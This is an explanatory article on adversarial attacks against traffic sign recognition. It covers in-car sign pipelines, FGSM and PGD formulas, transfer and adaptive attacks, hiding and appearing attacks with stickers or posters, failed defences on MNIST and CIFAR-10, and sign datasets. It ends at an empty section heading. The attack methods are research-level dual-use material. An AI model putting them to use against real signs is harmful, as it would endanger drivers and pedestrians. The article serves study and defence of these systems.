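# From handwritten digits to road signs: adversarial attacks on traffic sign recognition and what they mean for road safety

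## How cars read traffic signs and what an adversarial example is

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the vehicle function that finds road signs in camera images, identifies them and passes the result to the driver or to the car's own controls. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 had windshield cameras for sign recognition. The software behind these cameras increasingly consists of neural networks, and researchers have known for over a decade that a deliberate and often slight change to an image can make a neural network misidentify its contents. In an adversarial attack on a traffic sign, someone alters the sign, or what the camera sees of it, so that the software gets it wrong while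 a person would still read it correctly.

An attack of this kind can work on a model in a laboratory but fail on a car. Even if it works on the car, it may endanger nobody, because the driver is paying attention or the junction is empty. People often take evidence that an attack works on a model as evidence that it works on a car, or evidence that it works on a car as evidence that it is dangerous, so it helps to know how a camera image of a sign leads a car to brake.

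### From the sign to the dashboard or the brakes

In a car's camera image, a stop sign 200 metres ahead can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm. The car's motion can blur those pixels. A rolling shutter, which records the image row by row, can skew them, and rain, glare or darkness can wash them out.

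The software then has to find the sign in the full frame and name it. Edge-TSR, a system described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), does these two jobs separately on a small in-car computer. One network draws boxes around anything that resembles a sign. The software drops boxes too small to read, widens the others slightly to include the sign's border, and cuts them out of the frame. A second network scores each cut-out for 41 sign categories, and the highest-scoring category becomes the label. Other designs use a single network for both jobs, as in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026). Attack research is similarly divided between attacks on sign classifiers, which name the sign in an image already cropped to it, and attacks on sign detectors, which must find and name the signs in a whole road scene.

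A car at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to cover the last 100 metres before a sign. At 16 frames per second, roughly the rate Mishra and colleagues recorded in a road trial, the camera captures more than 100 images of that sign, and the labels differ between frames. Edge-TSR therefore tracks each sign from frame to frame, keeps its last five classifications and outputs the most common one. Once a label has come up often enough and with high enough scores, the software locks it, and only strong contrary evidence will change it. This raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over labelling each frame on its own. Even without an attacker, three existing recognition systems lost 20 to 30 points of detection performance when the same researchers moved them from still images to video. Many production cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Wang and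 colleagues call this design spatial memorisation, and it changes what an attacker has to achieve.

A car may correctly identify a sign that does not apply to it. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore includes interpreting signs as driving constraints in the recognition task. In the Qualcomm design, software uses lane geometry from a map to discard signs that belong to other roads. It also discards signs seen from behind and, when planning, any sign more than 100 metres away. At 30 metres per second, that distance leaves about 3.3 seconds to react.

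Some maps also store the signs themselves, so the car can compare them with the camera's reading. Cars differ in how much they rely on the map. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, describes a driver-assistance feature that relies mainly on the forward cameras but also uses satellite positioning and map data. Tesla warns that even the newest map lacks some stop signs. When the system detects our stop sign while cruise control or the steering assistant is on, the display shows a red line where the car will stop. The car slows to a halt at that line, and the driver presses the accelerator to go on. If no red line appears, the car does not slow down, and Tesla holds the driver responsible for noticing.

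Most cars respond more mildly to speed limit signs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires intelligent speed assistance to display the limit to a driver who exceeds it, and either to warn the driver or to try to hold the car to the limit. Manufacturers can use cameras, map data or both to determine the limit, and the system must get it right for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive on real roads. The driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder.

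A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to make that correction, so its designers add other sources of information. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's robotaxis use cameras to read signs, lidar (a laser scanner) to measure three-dimensional shape and radar to track speed. Lidar can also help to establish whether a stop sign in the camera image is only a reflection in a shop window, according to Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021). The cars also use a detailed map that includes stop signs, even those that face cross traffic (Waymo, 2020). Separate software checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

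These are a company's descriptions of its own product, but they suggest where the extra sensors would help. Lidar can confirm that a solid plate stands at the roadside, but the cameras still have to read it, so lidar probably offers less protection against a sticker that changes only the sign's face. A map that already contains the stop sign would help more, though it may not help with a temporary stop sign at roadworks, which Waymo's cars have to handle in real time.

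### What counts as an adversarial example

Call the original image $x$, its true label $y$, and the label that the model outputs $f(x)$. Suppose the model gets the original right, so $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$ that is close to $x$ and for which

$$f(x') \neq y.$$

That is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label counts as success. In the targeted form, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and needs $f(x') = t$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat targeted attacks as more powerful, since an attacker who can reach a chosen label can try each wrong label and keep the easiest. Results depend on the choice of target, so they report results separately for the easiest wrong label, the hardest and a random one. They also point out that a model with 80% accuracy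 already misclassifies one unchanged image in five, which is why the definition includes the condition $f(x) = y$.

The word "close" stands in for the requirement that a person would still read the image correctly. No formula captures human perception exactly, so researchers use simple distances between lists of pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Three are common:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
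- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

An image of four grey pixels is enough to show how they come apart. Let the original values be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Change | New values | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten one pixel by 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
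| Brighten every pixel by 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large by $L_2$, but a test that limits $L_\infty$ to 0.2 permits only the second, and a test that allows one altered pixel permits only the first. The limit on $L_\infty$ is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and much of the research on small images reports results at a fixed $\varepsilon$. This limit suits faint changes spread over a whole picture. A sticker on a road sign is more like the first row of the table because it makes large changes in only a few places, so a model that withstands every change within a small $\varepsilon$ may still fail against a sticker.

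The allowed change can be very small. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. In what they call an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the last binary digit of pixel values, which shifts each changed value by one step.

### How an attacker computes one

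Training a neural network means adjusting its internal parameters, $\theta$, to reduce the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the network gives the true label, $y$, a low score. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the pixels of the image, $x$, to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. A negative entry means that darkening the pixel raises the loss.

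The quickest method takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this fast gradient sign method as

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where sgn replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 according to its sign. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction hurts the model. Suppose the gradient for the four-pixel image is 0.5, −2.0, 0.1 and −0.3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The new values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. To a first approximation the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3), or 0.29. The sum in that bracket has one term per pixel, so in an image with thousands of pixels a great many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

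The approximation holds only near the starting image, because the gradient itself changes as the pixels do. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps, of size $\alpha$, and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step leaves that set. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, if a pixel started at 0.2 and has reached 0.32, the projection moves it back to 0.3. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead takes steps that reduce the loss for the chosen label $t$.

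To test how well PGD finds the worst allowed change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final loss values were close together. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find a much more damaging change. Their experiments could not rule out a rare, far worse one that PGD misses, so a model's resistance to PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

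Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that produces the wanted label, instead of fixing a budget in advance. Their results are therefore given as an average size of change, while results for fixed-budget attacks are given as a success rate at a given $\varepsilon$.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it directly requires full knowledge of the model. An attack that assumes this knowledge is called a white-box attack. White-box attacks are a hard test for a defence, but someone putting stickers on a road sign would not have that knowledge, because carmakers do not publish their recognition software.

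That person would need a transfer attack, which means computing the change on a substitute model and then trying it on the real target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools another, even when the two learned from different training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this by training the attacker's model on one half of a set of images and the target on the other half, then checking how many of the attacker's images also fooled the target. Wang and colleagues consider transfer from publicly available models the most realistic threat to production cars, because nobody has an effective general way to reconstruct the software inside them.

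An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows about. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is a weak test. For example, Carlini and Wagner examined a defence that retrains the network with an extra label meaning "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught attacks computed on the undefended network. When they computed the attack on the retrained network, they succeeded every time, with changes that were only 10% larger on average.

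Attacks on a detector can cause failures other than a wrong label. In a hiding attack, which Wang and colleagues associate with sticker patches on a genuine sign, the system misses a real sign. In an appearing attack, which they associate with printed posters of a whole sign, it reports a sign that is not there. At our junction, the car may drive through without slowing if it misses the stop sign, or brake where following traffic does not expect it if it detects a false one.

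### Origins and the two standard image sets

By 2004, security researchers were studying how to evade linear classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks. Carlini and Wagner credit Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with the first such attacks on neural networks, in which an image that looked similar to the original received a different label. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) then introduced the fast gradient sign method and argued that $L_\infty$ was the right measure of distance between the two images.

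Much of the early work on attacks and defences used two collections of small images. One of them, MNIST, consists of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel is a single brightness value, and the model assigns each picture one of ten labels, 0 to 9.

CIFAR-10 consists of colour pictures of ten kinds of object, including trucks and aeroplanes. MNIST also has ten labels, but Carlini and Wagner describe CIFAR-10 as substantially harder to classify.

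## Why robustness on handwritten digits did not carry over

In 2017 researchers trained a network that still read 89% of MNIST digits correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by as much as 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network trained the same way labelled fewer than half of the pictures correctly, although the attacker could change each pixel only about a tenth as much. Some other defences that helped on digits did nothing on CIFAR-10. MNIST images have properties that make them easier to defend, and photographs of road signs lack those properties.

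### Nearly black and white pixels

Most MNIST pixels are either completely black (0) or completely white (1). A defender can exploit this by rounding every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before the image reaches the network. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white pixel to 0.7, but rounding restores both to their original values.

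Rounding does not protect grey pixels in this way. A pixel at 0.48 would normally round to black, but an attack that adds 0.03 brings it to 0.51, which rounds to white. Rounding has then turned a change of 0.03 into a change of 1. MNIST has few grey pixels, mostly along the edges of pen strokes, but a photograph of a stop sign has intermediate values almost everywhere, in the shaded red paint, the weathered white letters and the blurred rim. Rounding each pixel's three colour values would also leave only eight possible colours.

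Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested how much protection rounding alone gives. They trained an ordinary network on rounded digits and attacked it in many ways with a budget of 0.3. It still classified 64% of the digits correctly, while a similar network without rounding got every one wrong.

MNIST images also have almost empty borders. Each digit fits in a 20 by 20 box inside a 28 by 28 grid, so most pixels at the edge are 0 in nearly every image. This misled Hendrycks and Gimpel, who tried to detect adversarial examples with principal component analysis. The method rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much their weights vary across the training images. They found that adversarial examples had unusually large weights on the last patterns.

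In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the images' border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 patterns lie mostly on these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. A typical attack brightens the border slightly, so the detector can identify an attacked digit. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between attacked and ordinary pictures. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

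### The number of pixels

A network receives 784 numbers for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Networks often take images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers.

More inputs can help an attacker. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recount in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. Take a purely linear score, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. On such a score, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst change within the budget $\varepsilon$, which shifts the score by

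$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.03. In the third column of the table, the weights have an average size of 0.01 regardless of the number of inputs. In the fourth, the average size is also 0.01 at 784 inputs, but it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, as in common methods of setting a network's initial weights.

| Image | Inputs | Largest shift, weights of constant size | Largest shift, shrinking weights |
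|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 45 | 3.3 |

Random noise of the same strength would shift the score much less, because most of its effects cancel out. For the large photograph with weights of constant size, randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.03 typically shifts the score by about 0.12, compared with 45 for the attack.

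The attacker's advantage depends heavily on how the weights change during training. If they shrink in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the largest shift stays at 0.24 for every image size. The calculation therefore shows only that the advantage can grow with image size.

The number of inputs alone also cannot explain the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Researchers commonly let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. If the weights were the same size for both datasets, the largest shift in a linear model's output would be 2.4 on MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, so the digits should be harder to defend. They were easier to defend, more likely because MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white.

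### Ten detectors on two sets of images

Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors was an early warning against relying on MNIST. They tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one that knows its type but must use a transfer attack, and one that is fully informed and can tailor a white-box attack to it.

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had, so they found six of the ten methods much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the defense. Against a fully informed attacker, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a substantial difference, but only on simple images.

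The best defence on MNIST was kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues had proposed. It uses the output of the network's last hidden layer, just before the scores for each label. If the network labels a picture "7", the detector compares that output with the outputs for training images of sevens. If it lies far from all of them, the picture gets a low density score and the detector flags it as an attack.

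On the MNIST digits, the defence forced the attacker to make larger changes, averaging 3.81 by $L_2$ instead of 2.05, and people begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against an attacker who did not know about it, because 80% of the adversarial examples got a higher density score than the pictures they were made from. Carlini and Wagner believe that the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by its most similar training examples. Similar methods were already known to work well on MNIST.

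Another of Feinman's detectors partly carried over. It switches off random parts of the network, classifies the picture again, and repeats this about 30 times. If the answers vary too much, it treats the picture as an attack. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when attackers did not know about it. A fully informed attacker still beat it 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as without the detector, though still too small for people to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

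CIFAR-10 pictures are so easy to attack that a large percentage improvement may have little practical value. Without any defence, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.07 per pixel on MNIST and 0.003 per colour value on CIFAR-10, which is less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A detector that Metzen and colleagues had designed for CIFAR-10 raised the average there by 34%, to 0.227, but nobody could tell the attacked pictures from the originals.

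False alarms also became a problem. A classifier with an extra "adversarial" label had caught 98.5% of the altered digits from an attacker unaware of the defense. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of such attacks meant also flagging 40% of ordinary images. A traffic sign system with that false alarm rate would reject two in five genuine signs, too many for practical use in a car.

A weak comparison can make a defence look better than it is, even on MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues defended a simple network by feeding it only the 25 most important patterns from a principal component analysis. Fooling it then took changes nearly three times as large as when it used all 784 patterns. But an undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images, was both more accurate and harder to attack than the defended simple network.

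Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to evaluate on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 reasonable for the time being and expected that better defences would need harder tests, such as ImageNet. They also recommended testing with strong attacks that target the defence, reporting false alarms as well as detections, and publishing code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because those had come without code.

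### The same training on digits and photographs

The network that read 89% of attacked digits came from Mądry and colleagues. Their method, adversarial training, computes attacks during training and teaches the network to label the attacked images correctly. Written as a formula, it seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for a given image. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of this worst-case loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner part with PGD and used many steps and restarts when they tested the trained network.

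| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per pixel value | 0.3 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest white-box attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

The last two rows are for the adversarially trained networks. These were a large improvement over ordinarily trained networks, whose accuracy fell to 6.4% on MNIST after a single-step attack and 3.5% on CIFAR-10 after a 20-step one. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, by almost 8 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.4 on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

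The MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect most of its parameters, and they found that it had learned something close to rounding. Its first layer had 32 filters, which normally combine neighbouring pixels. Training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter no longer combines pixels. It computes

$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel value $x$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The output is 0 for every pixel below a threshold. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 still produces 0. The rest of the network therefore worked on three copies of the digit, cut off at different brightness levels.

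The network learned these filters through adversarial training. They were an efficient solution for images whose pixels are nearly black or white, but they would discard useful detail from a photograph. The filters were also only part of the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built similar filters and other features of the trained network into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

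The protection also ended close to the training budget: accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 did not succeed above 0.3. The paper describes this as understandable, since changes of that size are easy to see.

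### What the digit network still missed

Schott and colleagues obtained the trained MNIST network and attacked it under all three measures of distance. They did the same to an ordinary network, the one that rounds its input, and two versions of their own design. The table shows the share of digits each network still classified correctly after the most effective attack on each image.

| Network | Every pixel by up to 0.3 ($L_\infty$) | Total change up to 1.5 ($L_2$) | Up to 12 pixels ($L_0$) |
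|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Schott and colleagues' design | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Schott and colleagues' design with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best on the measure it was trained for but worst on the number of pixels an attacker had to change. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with nine or fewer for the ordinary network. For stickers on road signs, this weakness matters more than a high score at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

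Rounding had a similarly narrow effect. It raised the score of Schott and colleagues' own design from 8% to 77% on the $L_\infty$ test but halved its score on the $L_2$ test. The limit of 0.3 also favoured the adversarially trained network. At 0.35, the version of their design with rounding would have scored much higher than that network.

Mądry and colleagues had reported that their network resisted even large $L_2$ changes well, but they had tested it with PGD. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's final answers and no gradient. It fooled the network on half of the digits with changes of 1.4 or less, whereas with PGD this had taken changes above 5. The network's thresholding filters may explain the gap. Below the threshold their output is flat, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no information about which way to change the pixel.

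The adversarially trained network also classified meaningless images with high confidence. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a "1" with more than 90% probability, although the result did not look like a digit to a person. They concluded that the network had not learned the features people use to recognise digits, and that even MNIST remained unsolved.

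Their alternative uses a separate trained model of what each digit looks like. To classify an image, it searches for the closest image that each of the ten models can produce and picks the digit with the best match. The version with rounding kept at least 39% accuracy on all three measures, while every other network they tested fell to 22% or lower on at least one. The images that fooled either version often looked ambiguous to people too. They acknowledged that the design makes gradients hard to compute, which may have protected it from some attacks. It also performed poorly beyond MNIST, classifying only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in a preliminary experiment.

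### Testing a defence on the hardest images it claims

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, all from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. If a defence was claimed to work on both MNIST and another dataset, they tested it only on the larger one.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves the attacker with a gradient that is missing, random or misleading, so gradient-based attacks like PGD fail. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds another way to search for them will succeed.

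Thermometer encoding, a close relative of rounding, shows how this happens. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of it.

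Thermometer encoding turns pixel values into a few fixed levels, which had looked like a natural extension of what worked on digits. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy in the same evaluation without the encoding, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness. The approach did not carry over from digits because CIFAR-10 has too many pixel values near the boundaries between levels.

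Six of the seven methods with obfuscated gradients claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and none of those six kept more than 9% accuracy under attack. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55%, but Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST because its inventors made no claim for CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN replaces each input with a similar digit produced by a second network. Athalye and colleagues found that this network can reproduce the attacker's changes, although the defence relies on its being unable to do so. They concluded that a perfect version of the defence would have kept 0%, and that only the imperfect search for a replacement digit had hindered their attack.

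### What MNIST is still good for

MNIST is useful for developing a defence because testing on it takes little compute. The networks are small, so a researcher can run many attacks on them or inspect their parameters, as Mądry and colleagues did. Mistakes in the test are also easier to find. Once the budget exceeds 0.5, for instance, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell the images apart. Mądry and colleagues used this to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing with only a single-step attack.

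Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs that researchers can check for on digits. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. Allowing larger changes to the image should cause more errors, and allowing unlimited changes should fool the network every time. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably not working properly, and the defence's score is weak evidence of robustness.

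Small images also suit formal verification, which tries to prove that a network has some property instead of searching for counterexamples. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) uses MNIST to test a method for building networks to meet a stated robustness requirement. These networks are unusually simple because their weights take only two values, and the experiment allowed changes at no more than four positions in each image. Even so, there were too many possible inputs to list, so the researchers used a sample of them in the requirement.

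A proof and an attack can also be compared on the same network. For their own MNIST network, Schott and colleagues calculated that the smallest successful change has an average $L_2$ size of at least 0.69, assuming their search for the closest matching digit finds the true optimum. The best attacks they tried needed a median change of 2.3. Better attacks, better proofs or both could narrow the gap.

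Failure on MNIST is usually more informative than success. A defence that cannot protect simple digits with nearly black and white pixels is unlikely to protect photographs, and testing on MNIST reveals this with little effort. There are exceptions, such as Feinman's randomised detector, which caught more of the attacks designed without knowledge of it on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Success on MNIST is a reason to try a defence on harder images, but it is little evidence of how a car will read a sign.

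### Where scores stand in 2026

The scores from 2017 and 2018 are now out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has made results much easier to compare by testing defences under common conditions with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024 and tested at the budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used.

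*Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from the same ranking, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, and treats the highest as the state of the art. A copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists another model slightly higher, at 71.07%, with 93.27% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Both models date from 2023 and used 50 million extra synthetic images in training. Newer models may have scored higher, so 71% is best read as a minimum for the current record.

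That is a substantial gain on the 45.8% of 2017, and AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20-step PGD attack used for the older figure. Still, an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 can make one of the best models mislabel 29% of pictures. The CIFAR-10 score also remains below the one Mądry and colleagues achieved on MNIST in 2017 against changes almost ten times as large.

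These percentages do not carry over to ImageNet, where the usual test has 1,000 labels and tests of robustness often allow only smaller changes to the picture. The number of labels can make a large difference even when the pictures stay the same size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for a recent defence on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 labels. On CIFAR-10 the network classified 86.36% of unaltered pictures correctly and 48.10% under the most damaging attack. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 61.07% and 22.07%. A sign classifier has a number of labels between these two (41 in the case of Edge-TSR), but many road signs share a shape and colour scheme and differ only in a small symbol or a number.

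## What road-sign datasets add and what they leave out

Most research on attacks against sign classifiers uses two sets of sign photographs, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and the American LISA set. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers mostly developed attack methods on general image sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied them to these two. Sign photographs have the intermediate pixel values, blur and lookalike categories that MNIST lacks. But most attack studies use close crops of single signs, so their results apply to the classifier, not to the whole traffic sign recognition system.

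### From cropped signs to full street scenes

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) built GTSRB from about ten hours of video recorded on German roads during the day in March, October and November 2010. They cropped 51,840 images from the video, each showing one sign with a narrow margin, and sorted them into 43 categories.

LISA consists of 6,610 whole video frames, some in greyscale, taken from several cameras and containing 7,855 labelled signs (UC San Diego, *The LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*). Attack researchers usually cut the signs out and resize them before classification. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* for two networks that later studies have often attacked, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on unaltered signs.

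Other datasets require the software to find the signs first. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (GTSDB), from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which also produced GTSRB, has 600 training scenes and 300 test scenes with up to six signs each. Some scenes have no signs, which tests whether a detector raises false alarms. Tsinghua-Tencent 100K is a much larger detection dataset of Chinese streets, and the Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs (ARTS) covers American roads. The most varied dataset, presented in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, contains street photographs from around the world, about half of them fully labelled.

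| Set | Images | Classes | Colour | Image size in pixels | View | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | Greyscale | 28 × 28 | Cropped | United States |
| GTSRB | 51,840 | 43 | Colour | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 | Cropped | Germany |
| LISA | 6,610 | 47 | Mixed | 640 × 480 to 1,024 × 522 | Full scene | United States |
| GTSDB | 900 | 3 broad groups | Colour | 1,360 × 800 | Full scene | Germany |
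| Tsinghua-Tencent 100K | 100,000 | 45 in the usual test | Colour | 2,048 × 2,048 | Full scene | China |
| Mapillary | 105,000 | 400 | Colour | Varies | Full scene | Worldwide |

The smallest GTSRB images measure 15 by 15 pixels in three colours, which gives 675 values, fewer than the 784 in an MNIST digit. The smallest signs in LISA measure 6 by 6 pixels. Researchers enlarge such crops to a fixed size, often 128 by 128 for LISA. This adds no detail about the sign, but it lets a digital attacker adjust more than 16,000 pixels separately where the camera recorded only 36. A sticker on the real sign could not produce such a fine pattern in a photo taken from the same distance.

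### The competition against human readers

GTSRB became famous for a 2011 contest in which the winning program classified traffic signs more accurately than people did. The program, a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA, classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. To measure human performance, Stallkamp and colleagues divided the test images among 32 people, who averaged 98.84%. They also tested eight people on a smaller sample and had the best of them label the entire test set over several sessions, which gave 99.22%. The second-best network in the contest reached 98.31%, below both human results.

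The human participants saw each cropped image in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, but they had to read single, often tiny images with no road around them and no second look. More than 70% of the best reader's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly at low resolution. That reader made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels. A driver approaching a sign eventually sees it at that size, so the contest took away much of what makes people good at reading signs.

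The winning networks made different mistakes from people. One diamond-shaped priority sign accounted for more than 15% of the networks' errors, because over-exposure had washed out its yellow centre in about half of its pictures. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more, and two came from slightly off-centre crops that people read easily. The networks beat the best human reader on speed limits (99.47% against 98.32%) but did slightly worse on triangular danger signs and on signs with a unique shape, such as the stop sign.

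The margin of victory was also thin, at 0.24 percentage points, or about 30 images. The test set contains 30 images of every physical sign, so the gap could have disappeared if the networks had consistently misclassified one more sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference statistically significant ($p = 0.014$), but their test assumes that the images are independent, even though each set of 30 shows the same sign.

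The record has since risen to 99.71%, according to the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik. Top results are now so close to perfect that the score no longer distinguishes good classifiers from one another, and it never measured road safety. It counts every error equally, whether the network confuses two speed limits or two warnings about animals. The test pictures all came from the same ten hours of daytime driving as the training pictures, and each contains one of the 43 listed sign types.

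### What a cropped image leaves out

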